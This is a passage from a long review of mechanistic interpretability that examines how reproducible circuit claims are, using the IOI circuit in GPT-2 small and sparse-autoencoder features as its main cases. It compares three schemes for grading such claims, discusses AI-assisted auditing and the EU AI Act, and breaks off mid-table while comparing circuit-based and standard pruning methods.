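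These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only by an unimportant connection. A harder task with varied prompts, specificity controls and several kinds of ablation would rule out more candidates. But Méloux and colleagues point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. Choosing the smallest circuit did not solve it in their experiments.

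Whether disagreement between analysts matters depends on the claim. "These 300 edges reproduce 90% of the behaviour under mean ablation" can be true even if a second analyst finds 300 different edges, and the second analyst can check it by running the first analyst's circuit, without repeating the search. "The model identifies the indirect object in its late layers" describes the model as a whole, so if equally defensible analyses point to early layers, the first analyst doesn't have enough evidence to claim it.

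Agreement can also be misleading. If a standard required all analysts to use the same metric, ablation and threshold, they would agree much more often, but the model would still have just as many valid explanations.

Méloux and colleagues describe a more pragmatic position, in which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Under that view, analysts should compare their circuits' predictions rather than their lists of edges. Two circuits that predict the same effect from ablating the Name Mover Heads agree on a testable claim. If their predictions differ, an experiment can show which is wrong. Mahale's rule could work this way if it tested a prediction about an intervention.

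### Features from another random seed

Some circuits connect features instead of attention heads and MLPs. An *attribution graph*, for example, shows how features influence one another and the model's output on a particular prompt. The features come from a separately trained model, such as a sparse autoencoder, so the analyst starts making choices before searching for a circuit.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Features varied with the seed in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features, depended more on the seed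 than an older type did, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

An edge in an attribution graph can reappear only if the features at both ends do. If this 30% rate applied to every feature in the graph, and the chances were independent, only 9% of the edges could reappear. A rate of 80% would raise that to 64%.

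The features that matter most are probably more stable than the rest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

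The unstable features still lay in subspaces that reappeared across seeds, so they were not just noise. This suggests that different autoencoders divide the same region of the activations in different ways. An analyst could therefore report the features that share a subspace as a single node and ablate the whole subspace, instead of naming each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several seeds to build more stable autoencoders, without losing explained variance.

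This is encouraging for attribution graphs, but it doesn't establish how stable they are. A feature that matters little on average could still be important for the one prompt a graph describes, especially if it responds to a rare pattern there. Many attribution graphs also use transcoders, which are trained to imitate an MLP's computation and may not be equally sensitive to the seed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists the uniqueness of feature-based circuits as an open question.

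Two analysts who download the same autoencoder start with identical features, so their agreement can't show whether those features depend on the training seed. To test this, at least one of them has to rebuild the graph with an autoencoder trained from another seed. They can then match features by their directions or by the text that activates them, and mark which nodes and edges have a counterpart. If a node has none, the analyst can still report the effect of ablating it, but should be cautious about describing it as a concept that the model itself uses.

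## Grading schemes applied to one circuit

The IOI circuit has passed some tests and failed others. Three published schemes offer ways to condense a mixed record like this into a grade, which can be a label or a short list of marks.

The grades below are all for the same modest claim, that Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, together with all the MLPs, produce the IOI behaviour in GPT-2 small on sentences built from templates. The grades are based on the original paper and later ones.

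### The five tiers of Mechanistic Validity

The Mechanistic Validity website, last updated in May 2026, has about 27 criteria. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* sorts them by the question they help to answer:

- *Construct*: is the claimed mechanism a coherent concept?
- *Measurement*: are the instruments trustworthy?
- *Internal*: do the experiments establish cause?
- *External*: does the result hold elsewhere?
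- *Interpretive*: does the explanation stay within the evidence?

The site's main pages name no author and mention no outside review, so it is unclear who assigned its grades or whether anyone else checked them.

Each tier requires a minimum set of evidence. A "Proposed" claim is precise enough to test but has no causal support. A "Causally suggestive" claim has evidence of necessity. "Mechanistically supported" adds evidence of sufficiency and specificity, and "Triangulated" adds agreement between methods with different weaknesses. "Validated (within scope)" means the account is complete within stated limits.

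A claim earns a tier only if it meets every requirement of that tier and of the tiers below it. New evidence can lower its grade. Under a weakest-link rule, unreliable measurement keeps a claim at Proposed however good the other evidence is. Two verdicts are separate from the tiers. "Underdetermined" means that the evidence fits several accounts about equally well, and "Disconfirmed" means that a key prediction failed or that the effect came from the measurement procedure.

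The table applies the requirements in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* to the IOI circuit.

| Tier | Requirement | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A named mechanism with stated boundaries | Met | 26 heads in seven classes |
| | A prediction that could fail | Met | Name Mover Heads should copy names |
| | A measurement by a named method | Met | 87% under mean ablation |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more damage than ablating a random circuit of equal size | Met | Shi and colleagues found this for random circuits drawn from outside the published one |
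| | A large effect | Met | The circuit alone keeps a logit difference of 3.10, against 3.56 for the full model |
| | A claim at the same level as the evidence | Met | The claim is only about which components matter |
| Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency | Met | 87% under mean ablation, though other ablations give different scores |
| | Specificity | Untested | Mechanistic Validity lists no test on unrelated tasks |
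| | Replication across two of: templates, ablations, seeds | Unmet | The result holds across templates but not ablations |
| | A bootstrap interval showing a reliable score | Untested | The 87% has no published interval |
| | A published reference point for the score | Met | Wang and colleagues' cruder circuit scores 97% |
| Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions, with the overlap reported | Untested | The Name Movers' weights fit their role, but there is no systematic comparison for the whole circuit |
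| | Presence in two new kinds of prompt or two model sizes | Met | Later searches on two variants of the task found the same heads |
| | Overlap between circuits from different searches | Unmet | Mahale's circuits were mostly in early layers in 47.9% of specifications and late layers in 43.6% |
| | Three testable predictions, two confirmed by different methods | Met | Ablation and weight analysis both support the Name Movers' role |
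| Validated | Success on all five types of validity | Unmet | Specificity and reliability are untested |
| | A known function for every component | Unmet | The circuit needs the MLPs but does not explain them |
| | A new numerical prediction, confirmed after it was stated | Untested | Wang and colleagues preregistered none |
| | A tested boundary where the mechanism stops working | Untested | No systematic test |
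| | Coverage of representative inputs | Untested | The original tests used template sentences |

The circuit is therefore graded Causally suggestive. It lacks good results on specificity, replication and reliability, and it needs all three to reach the next tier.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* reaches the same tier after checking the circuit against all 27 criteria. It passes the circuit on nine, gives a partial, mixed or weak mark on nine, and lists the other nine as untested or unreported. Its overall verdict adds "approaching Mechanistically supported", although the site's rules don't allow a position between tiers.

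Some details in the case study look wrong. It says that the circuit alone reproduces 87% of the behaviour and that ablating the circuit removes 87%. Wang and colleagues' 87% is for what the circuit reproduces alone, and backup routes can make the two figures very different. The case study also says that removing a single Name Mover lowered the logit difference by about 1.2, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that knocking out all the Name Movers lowered it by 5%, or about 0.18. It also credits Méloux and colleagues' 2025 paper with finding alternative IOI circuits, but that paper's experiments used small networks trained on logic gates and handwritten digits. The tier still holds despite these errors because Shi and colleagues' tests independently support necessity.

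A stronger claim could get a lower grade from the same experiments. Wang and colleagues also proposed an algorithm, in which some heads detect the repeated name, others (the S-Inhibition Heads) steer attention away from it, and the Name Movers copy the remaining name. In the case study, this claim passes the check that it matches its evidence, but the study's own chart of experiments and conclusions lists no valid evidence for an algorithm. If the chart is right, the claim fails a requirement for Causally suggestive and is graded Proposed instead.

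A tentative LessWrong post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…*, raises a further doubt. It reports that the signal from the heads that detect a repeated word is not enough by itself to suppress that word much. The author did no patching, so the result is a reason to test the algorithm again but falls well short of disconfirming it.

### A checklist and a letter grade

Lan and colleagues offer a shorter checklist for claims about minimal circuits. A language model reads a written explanation and marks whether it contains clear evidence for each guideline. Their example is a toy explanation of an IOI circuit, which satisfies eight guidelines and fails two. Wang and colleagues' circuit gets the same result when later evidence counts:

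| Guideline | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a minimal or sparse circuit | Met | Wang and colleagues set a minimality criterion |
| Sufficiency | Met | 87% under mean ablation |
| Necessity | Met | More damage than from random circuits drawn from outside it |
| Small circuit | Met | 26 of 144 heads, with every MLP left on |
| Robustness on new data | Met | The same heads appear in two variants of the task |
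| No cherry-picking | Met | Wang and colleagues averaged over many sentences and reported the tests the circuit failed |
| Causal validation | Met | Path patching and ablation |
| Null baselines | Met | Shi and colleagues' random circuits |
| Several seeds | Untested | GPT-2 small is a single trained model |
| Ties in greedy pruning | Untested | Eight backup heads was one of several defensible cut-offs |

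The checklist has no row for specificity, so a circuit that GPT-2 small needs for all text could pass. It also doesn't require a test of minimality, unless the grader applies "necessity" to each component separately. The IOI circuit still gets eight out of ten, even though Shi and colleagues removed about a fifth of its edges without making it less faithful.

Lan and colleagues grade circuits directly on minimality, from A down to E. They use *probabilistic soft logic*, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The researcher enters whether the circuit is sufficient, how large it is and how much performance falls when each edge is removed. Weighted rules then estimate how "critical" or "removable" each edge is, and from those values how "minimal" the circuit is. The minimality value determines the grade.

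The paper's appendix doesn't give enough detail to grade the IOI circuit. It lists cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60 without matching them to letter grades, and it gives no rule for calculating minimality. The simplest rule would subtract the removable share of edges from 1. If a fifth of the edges are removable, the IOI circuit would score 0.8, which is probably somewhere between A− and D.

One input is also circular. The researcher is supposed to supply the circuit's "removable mass", which is a sum or average of the removability values that the system is supposed to infer. Sufficiency is a yes-or-no input, so with a threshold of 85%, the IOI circuit would count as sufficient under mean ablation but not under an ablation that gave 50%.

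Even a repaired formula would not prove that a circuit is minimal, because testing edges one at a time can miss a smaller circuit made of different edges. *Same behavior, different mechanism* adds that the number of experiments a certificate requires grows with the inverse square of the gap to the threshold, so ruling out a smaller circuit that misses the threshold by half as much takes four times as many experiments.

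### Scores without a grade

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes scores on five dimensions and leaves the overall judgement to the reader. In its protocol, the researcher first defines the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success, then chooses baselines. The researcher then applies the method with varied seeds and settings, evaluates the results on all five dimensions, and reports every score along with the failures.

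The review sets no pass marks. In the table, "met" means only that someone has reported a favourable result.

| Dimension | Measure | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Importance scores match patching effects | Met | Wang and colleagues measured patching effects directly |
| | Patching restores the behaviour in a corrupted run | Met | Asiaee measured 0.972, for a 13-head IOI circuit |
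| Completeness | Behaviour recovered | Met | 0.87 |
| | Share of prompts with a meaningful effect | Untested | The main scores are averages over prompts |
| Stability | Similar results under other settings | Unmet | The score depends on the ablation |
| | Similar results across seeds and paraphrases | Untested | Méloux and colleagues tested circuits from their own search |
| Causal validity | Necessity and sufficiency | Met | The evidence in the first table |
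| | Specificity | Untested | No listed test on unrelated tasks |
| | Behaviour survives swaps that the explanation says are harmless | Unmet | A forum result described by Lan and colleagues |
| Human interpretability | People predict the model better with the explanation | Untested | Wang and colleagues used their account to design misleading prompts, but this did not test other people's predictions |

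The forum result came from *causal scrubbing*, which replaces activations with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should remain. For IOI, the replacements preserved only a fraction of the original logit difference, though the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers.

Some of the formulas can mislead. Specificity, for example, is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and all the control behaviours, so the score depends on how many controls are used. If ablating a circuit harms IOI ten times as much as it harms each control task, the score is 10/11 (0.91) with one control and 10/19 (0.53) with nine, even though the circuit is equally selective in both cases. A reader therefore needs the separate effects as well as the ratio.

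Sensitivity to settings has a similar problem, because the score depends on how many settings a researcher tries. The review defines it as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. Trying more settings can widen the range but not narrow it, so a researcher who tries many will tend to report a less stable circuit than one who tries two. The review acknowledges that other metrics may suit some cases better, that any thresholds would need calibration, and that scoring all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies.

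### Why the results differ

The circuit scores eight out of ten on Lan and colleagues' checklist but reaches only the second-lowest of five tiers in Mechanistic Validity, although both grades rest on largely the same experiments. Most of the difference comes from specificity, which Mechanistic Validity requires before a claim can be promoted and the checklist leaves out. The two schemes also combine their marks differently. A missing control loses a circuit one tick on the checklist, but in Mechanistic Validity it can keep the circuit from rising no matter how many other tests the circuit passes.

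The schemes also use the same words for different things. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, completeness means how much of the behaviour the identified components account for, so the cruder IOI circuit, which recovered 97%, looks more complete than the detailed one. Wang and colleagues use the word for their head-removal test, on which the cruder circuit did worse. A report that only rates completeness as "high" is therefore ambiguous.

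Of the three schemes, Mechanistic Validity's tiers are the most useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on a circuit, because they show what is missing. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects a single score because two circuits can have the same score and need completely different follow-up experiments. But the tiers only help if the site applies them consistently.

### Contradictions between the site's pages

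*Verdicts* ranks Triangulated above Mechanistically supported, but *The Five Validity Types* ranks it below. The second order seems to be left over from an earlier version, because Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* and *Verdict Tier 2* both use the first order. Until someone corrects it, an author who reports "Triangulated" should link to the list of requirements they used.

The pages also differ on whether any published result is Validated. *The Five Validity Types* says no paper has reached that tier. *Verdicts* and Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* both place two results there. One is an account of how a toy transformer learned modular addition, and the other is a theory of how toy models pack many features into few dimensions. The narrow scope of these toy-model results may explain the disagreement, but it shouldn't exclude them from a tier whose full name is "Validated (within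 scope)".

Several other published claims get different grades on different pages:

| Claim | *Verdicts* | *Case Studies* |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than circuit | Mechanistically supported | Causally suggestive |
| Copy suppression, in which heads suppress wrong copies | Mechanistically supported | Causally suggestive |
| Docstring circuit | Underdetermined | Causally suggestive |
| Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences | Mechanistically supported, and a candidate for Triangulated | Triangulated |

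The IOI circuit is in the same tier on every page that grades it, but the reasons differ. In the case study, the circuit passes on sufficiency, with the caveat that the result depends on the ablation used. *Verdict Tier 2* lists sufficiency under resample ablation as still open. That page also gives 0.73 for the drop in the logit difference and 2.1 logits for the absolute effect. These figures don't match, whether 0.73 is in logits or is a share of the original 3.56, which would make the effect 2.6 logits.

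The minimum evidence changes too. *Verdict Anatomy* requires only patching and at least two forms of ablation for the Mechanistically supported tier. The IOI circuit has both once Miller and colleagues' re-tests are counted, so a grader could promote it if it only has to be tested with two forms of ablation, not pass both tests. But the same page describes specificity as "partially addressed" at this tier, and for IOI it hasn't been addressed at all.

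It is also unclear whether the weakest-link rule counts missing evidence as a failure. No one has shown that the 87% is unreliable, but it has no published interval. If missing evidence counted as a failure, the IOI circuit would drop to Proposed, along with most published circuits. The rule makes more sense if only a demonstrated failure counts, since the site doesn't require evidence of reliability until the middle tier.

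### Whether two graders would agree

Mechanistic Validity reports no test of agreement between graders. Its own pages differ from one another, which is a bad sign, and outside graders disagree with it too. The case study gives the IOI paper an "implicit pass" on falsifiability, while Lin and Liu's coder marked it "no". Both marks are defensible, because the case study accepts a prediction concrete enough to fail and Lin and Liu wanted an explicit test.

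The first table above and the case study differ on calibration for a similar reason. *Verdicts* requires one published reference point, which the cruder circuit provides. The case study requires a comparison with a gold standard or a circuit known to be correct, and finds none.

Graders would probably agree on factual questions, such as whether the authors named the ablation or included a random control. They are more likely to disagree about whether an effect is large enough to make "the computational story" coherent, or whether two tasks show "meaningful" separation. Numerical thresholds and worked examples for those criteria could reduce this disagreement.

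Graders should also agree more often on low grades than on high ones, because a claim has to meet every requirement for a tier. Two graders could disagree about the IOI circuit's calibration and still assign it the same tier, since its mark on specificity already keeps it out of a higher one. For a claim near the top tier, one disputed mark is enough to change the grade.

This would be easy to measure. Several people could independently grade the same 20 or 30 published circuits from the same papers and report their agreement on each criterion and on the final tier.

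### Whether a language model can do the grading

Lan and colleagues use their tool to show that a language model can fill in a scorecard, but they report no test of the tool's accuracy and describe its output as a suggestion for people to check. The tool reads only the written explanation, so an author could earn a tick by describing a control that the code never ran or ran incorrectly.

Their example of an audit is a hypothetical medical study in which the corrupted prompts, baselines and reproduced plots all look sound. When the auditors recalculate the results using the logit difference instead of the probability of the "urgent" label, several supposedly important components have little or no effect. A reader might suspect this from the paper, but would need the data and code to confirm it. *MechEvalAgent*, a project on evaluating AI research agents in interpretability, also argues for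 checking the work behind a paper as well as what the paper reports.

Lan and colleagues propose adding a logic system, which would make the final grade follow consistently from the entries. But if the language model mistakenly records a specificity test, the grade will still be based on that mistake.

The best available evidence on accuracy comes from a related task, the audit of claim wording by Joshi and colleagues, which relied on a language model. Of the 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Even small error rates add up when a circuit has to meet every requirement. If a model marked each requirement correctly 84% of the time, independently, a circuit that met all eight requirements for the Causally suggestive and Mechanistically supported tiers would get eight correct marks only about 25% of the time. This is a rough guide, because grading a control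 may be easier or harder than classifying a claim.

A reviewer today can sensibly use a language model to find the passage, number or line of code relevant to each criterion, and to mark an entry "untested" when the model finds nothing. The reviewer can then check the entries and assign the grade. To justify giving the model a larger role, developers would need to test it on papers with known omissions, including some that convincingly describe a control that was never run.

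### A one-page report form

The form below combines the minimum reporting in *Verdict Tier 2* and *Verdict Anatomy* with the checks from earlier sections. An author can write "untested" in any field, and a grader should be able to apply any of the three schemes using the completed form.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Claim | The components, behaviour, model and kind of prompt, in one sentence |
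| Level | Whether the claim covers only which components matter, or also what they compute |
| Discovery | Search method, metric, corruption, ablation and size cut-off, and how many other settings the author tried |
| Data | Number of independent prompts and templates, and whether the test prompts were separate from the discovery prompts |
| Baseline | The full model's score on clean and corrupted prompts |
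| Sufficiency | The circuit's score with the rest ablated, its confidence interval and the tolerance set beforehand |
| Necessity | The drop when the circuit is ablated, with its interval |
| Null controls | The same two results for random circuits of equal size, the number of draws, and any stricter null |
| Specificity | The effect of ablating the circuit on each unrelated task, listed separately |
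| Other ablations | Sufficiency and necessity under at least one other form of ablation |
| Minimality | Which components can be removed without loss, or "not claimed" |
| Stability | Mean overlap across resampled prompts, with circuit sizes and errors |
| Other methods | Overlap with a circuit found by a method with different assumptions |
| Rival explanations | Other circuits or algorithms that fit, and an experiment that would separate them |
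| Absent effects | The minimum detectable effect and equivalence margin for any claim that something does not matter |
| Failures | Every test the circuit failed, and every planned test the author dropped |
| Materials | Links to the code, prompts, model version and list of edges |
| Grade | Scheme and version, grade, grader, date, and the requirements that block the next grade |

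## Whether grading should be expected or required

Few authors will complete a form like this unless someone expects it of them, because it takes time and shows reviewers every failed or missing test. Researchers could adopt it voluntarily, a conference could require it, or a regulator could reject circuit claims that lack a grade from an outside body.

Lan and colleagues base their case for auditing on three premises: people outside the field can't tell good circuit claims from bad ones, bad claims could influence decisions about safety, and peer review doesn't reliably catch bad claims. Their conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, that grading would catch bad claims more reliably, which has the least evidence.

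### Two conflicting accounts of one network

Lan and colleagues' main example is a dispute about small networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging a list, and a list of five items has 120 of them. Each network receives two permutations and has to output the single permutation equivalent to applying both in turn. The 120 permutations, together with this rule for combining them, form a *group*. Each network has one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, so it should be unusually easy to interpret.

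In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix and find the answer by multiplying matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort permutations into classes called *cosets*, such as all the permutations that put item 1 in position 5. Each of these neurons fires only when the answer is outside its class. The 25 combinations of item and position give the output layer enough information to identify the answer. The ICML conference published both papers, a year apart.

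Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found a structure that both papers had missed. In their account, a neuron responds to the first permutation, *x*, with the value

bᵀρ(x)a,

where ρ(x) is a matrix that represents *x*, and *a* and *b* are fixed vectors. The vector *b* belongs to a small set of vectors that these matrices only rearrange. In their main example, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The neuron's response can therefore take at most five values, one for each vector that *b* can turn into, and the permutations that turn *b* into the same vector form a coset. The matrices from the first paper and the cosets from the second both appear in this formula.

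To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, and how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is too small to cancel the lead, the real network must be right on that input. A wrong explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy, but the guarantee still holds.

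Trying every input would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the calculation faster. The program based on Wu and colleagues' own explanation took a third of the time, but guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five items. They could not get a useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

This dispute shows that reviewers can accept two conflicting accounts of the same kind of network. But a checklist might not have revealed the problem, since Stander and colleagues had already tested their account causally and would have met a requirement for causal experiments. Progress came from a better explanation and a stricter test. Stander and colleagues also discussed the conflict in their paper, so readers knew about it before it was resolved.

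### How well the premises hold up

Even specialists find these claims hard to check, which is good evidence for the first premise. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reviews interpretability projects by running their code. Three of the authors reviewed 30 projects using the same checklists. They took 2.2 hours per project on average, and the agent reported 51 problems that they had not. When the agent could not see the code, or could not run it, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. Most outsiders are in a similar position because they have only the paper.

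The second premise is partly a prediction. Lan and colleagues say that medicine and other high-stakes fields underuse interpretability findings because nobody can certify them. If so, few decisions in those fields depend on circuits today. They give no evidence that the lack of certification is the main obstacle, and the findings may not be useful enough yet.

AI developers are a more immediate concern. Lan and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 *system card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the model and its safety tests, as an example of using interpretability to steer a model. When a developer uses such an experiment to support a safety judgement, readers need to know whether steering with a random direction of the same size would have had a similar effect.

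*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single score could mislead such readers. The paper, which presents the CircuitKIT software library, describes a search for the circuit behind refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests when the researchers patched the rest of the model with values from the other kind of request. But when they set the rest of the model to zero, the refusal score for harmful requests fell below the full model's score for harmless ones, so the isolated circuit leaned towards complying. A developer who reported only the first result could claim to have found the refusal mechanism without mentioning that it doesn't work alone.

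The evidence on peer review is mixed. In Bai and colleagues' sample, over 90% of projects had at least one failure of reproducibility, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. But AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects for the study, so these figures are weak evidence about peer review. The ten human-written projects are better evidence, and the failures that Bai and colleagues describe in them are less serious. One project lacked code for some of the experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. Such problems prevent readers from checking a paper's claims but don't show that the claims are wrong.

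### What other fields can show

Lan and colleagues support the fourth premise, that standards would help, with three precedents. MIAME specifies what biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. GRADE rates the certainty of medical evidence. High Integrity C++ is a set of rules for writing reliable software for cars, aircraft and other embedded systems. But Lan and colleagues give no figures on whether microarray studies became easier to reproduce, or on how often two GRADE raters agree.

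Of the precedents, MIAME is closest to a report form, because it lists the information another laboratory would need to repeat the work. Full compliance makes a replication possible but no more likely to succeed. CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, has the same limit, since authors can fully describe a badly designed trial.

GRADE is closer to Mechanistic Validity's tiers, but it normally rates a body of evidence, such as all the trials of a treatment. Most circuits have evidence from only one or two papers, so graders have much less to assess. Coding rules are easier to enforce because software can check many of them. The nearest equivalent in interpretability would be a program that reruns the random-circuit control.

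Bai and colleagues note that leading machine learning conferences already use checklists that ask authors about statistical significance and whether others can reproduce the main results. Missing significance tests were still the most common consistency failure in their sample. This is weak evidence against checklists, because two-thirds of the projects never went through a conference.

Interpretability researchers could test the fourth premise. If one conference adopted a report form and a similar one did not, an outside group could try to reproduce a random sample of the circuit papers each published before and after the change. The group should measure how many results reproduce, since authors could complete more forms without their findings becoming more reliable.

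### An open platform for audits

In a paper published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, Lan and colleagues ask researchers to develop guidelines on a public platform, and do not propose a finished grading scheme themselves. On the platform, anyone could post results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication, an extra ablation or a doubt about one plot. Much of this material already exists in forum comments, chat servers and social media threads, where newcomers may never find it. For example, the causal-scrubbing result on the IOI circuit appeared in a comment on a forum post.

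The guidelines would come from these discussions. A researcher might propose a test that should be run for every circuit paper, and link to evidence for the proposal. Others could then post results for or against it. Professional auditors would use the guidelines that hold up, and could look up the arguments behind each one.

The platform would also track the individual experiments and assumptions that each claim depends on. If an assumption proved false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following it. If it had linked the IOI circuit's 87% score to the choice of mean ablation, it would have alerted readers when Miller and colleagues published their re-tests. These alerts could be more useful than a grade alone, because readers would see which piece of evidence had changed.

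The difficulty is getting people to do the work. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's results brings little prestige, and suggest public reviewing portfolios and credit for small contributions. They have not yet recruited users and plan to gauge interest through surveys and workshops. They also leave several problems open:

- who would govern the guidelines
- how to balance minimum requirements with freedom of method
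- how to enforce the guidelines without discouraging new work
- how to check claims about the largest models, where exhaustive testing costs too much.

They add that people should test and refine an audit system in practice before adopting or trusting it. By that standard, their proposal isn't ready to become a requirement.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation, and its Annex IV lists the contents. Mahale quotes two passages from the text as amended in 2026. One requires providers to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and the other requires them to assess which technical measures would help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

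None of these passages mentions circuits. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of the evidence, but a provider could probably describe a system's general logic through its design, training and inputs, and explain how to interpret its outputs, without identifying any attention heads. Lan and colleagues themselves say the Act sets goals for transparency but leaves the method open.

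They find the same pattern in American rules. The US consumer finance regulator, for example, expects a lender that refuses credit because of someone's spending to say which behaviour led to the refusal. A circuit might help to identify that behaviour, but so might changing one input at a time and seeing whether the decision changes.

There is also still time before the high-risk duties apply, because the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

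The Act therefore gives no general reason to grade circuits. Grading becomes relevant if a provider chooses to rely on a circuit. An assessor would then have good reason to ask how well the claim about it holds up under other defensible settings, since Mahale found that two analyses of the IOI task, both using defensible settings, often led to different statements.

### Objections to a standard

Lan and colleagues disagree with researchers who think it is too early for standards. They argue that drafting should start now because a larger field will be harder to organise later, and that general methods such as activation patching will outlast any particular technique. But patching still gives conflicting results. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and tested each circuit in two ways. They also checked how many of 15 heads from the published circuit appeared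 among each method's 15 highest-ranked components.

| Search method | Score, rest of model patched | Score, rest of model set to zero | Published heads found | Time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 |

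EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG, looks perfect on the first test and poor on the second. CD-T, which traces contributions through the model without using gradients, scores well on both tests but ranks none of the published heads among its top 15 components. ACDC may look worse than it is because the researchers fixed the size of its circuit. A standard that set a pass mark on one of these scores could reject good circuits or accept bad ones. Requiring researchers to report both scores would avoid this and be easier to revise later.

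A pass mark also becomes a target. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues, who raised two common explanation scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. Stability can also be easy to achieve. In Llama-3.2-1B, Seth and colleagues' IOI circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.83 across three samples of prompts, above the threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest. But each circuit kept 371 of the model's 528 components, or 70%. Two random selections of that size would score about 0.54, and a circuit that large explains very little.

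Lan and colleagues would avoid universal thresholds and let guidelines depend on the case. This makes the guidelines harder to game but leaves more to the auditor's judgement, so auditors may disagree more often.

The worry about a false sense of rigour is harder to answer. Lan and colleagues say that passing an audit should count as one consideration among many, and Bai and colleagues say that passing their agent's checks does not guarantee quality. Specialists will understand this, but the argument for grading began with people who can't judge the evidence themselves, and they are the most likely to read a high grade as proof. A grade for them should include the missing tests and the permitted use in the same sentence, as in "Causally suggestive; not tested on unrelated tasks; not suitable as evidence that the model is safe."

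The time required depends heavily on the method. At the speeds in the table, repeating a search and its two tests 100 times would take about 2.4 hours with EAP-IG and 92 hours with ACDC. A fixed rule of 100 repetitions would therefore push small groups towards the faster methods, whether or not they suited the question. It would also make little sense for a researcher still looking for a hypothesis. Exempting exploratory work solves this only if authors label it clearly, because other researchers may otherwise cite a tentative circuit as established.

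No existing body is clearly fit to certify circuits. A certifier would need specialists independent of the developers, access to the models, and enough computing power to repeat the experiments. Lan and colleagues prefer an open process, partly because they worry that authorities who set standards could be corrupt or give no reasons. But an open platform can suffer from spam and popular but mistaken opinions. Lan and colleagues suggest filters for verified experts, though someone would still have to decide who counts as an expert.

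### Judging circuits by their usefulness

A different response is to judge a circuit by whether it helps anyone do something, rather than by whether it is the true mechanism. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues for "pragmatic" interpretability, which works on real models and judges progress by empirical results even when understanding is partial. The researcher Leo Gao defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change.

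Lan and colleagues argue, against the pragmatic view, that someone still has to define success. Researchers who say that a model "steers well" need to specify the tasks and show that those tasks resemble real use. This is a fair reply, but it supports standards for practical tests more than grades for mechanisms.

CircuitKIT allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence. In one experiment, Seth and colleagues removed 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using nine different methods to choose which parts to remove. They tested the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the full model scored 75.5%.

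| How the parts were chosen | Type | Share of accuracy kept | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, an estimate of how much the loss would change | Standard | 103% | 78% |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 99% | 74% |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 93% | 70% |
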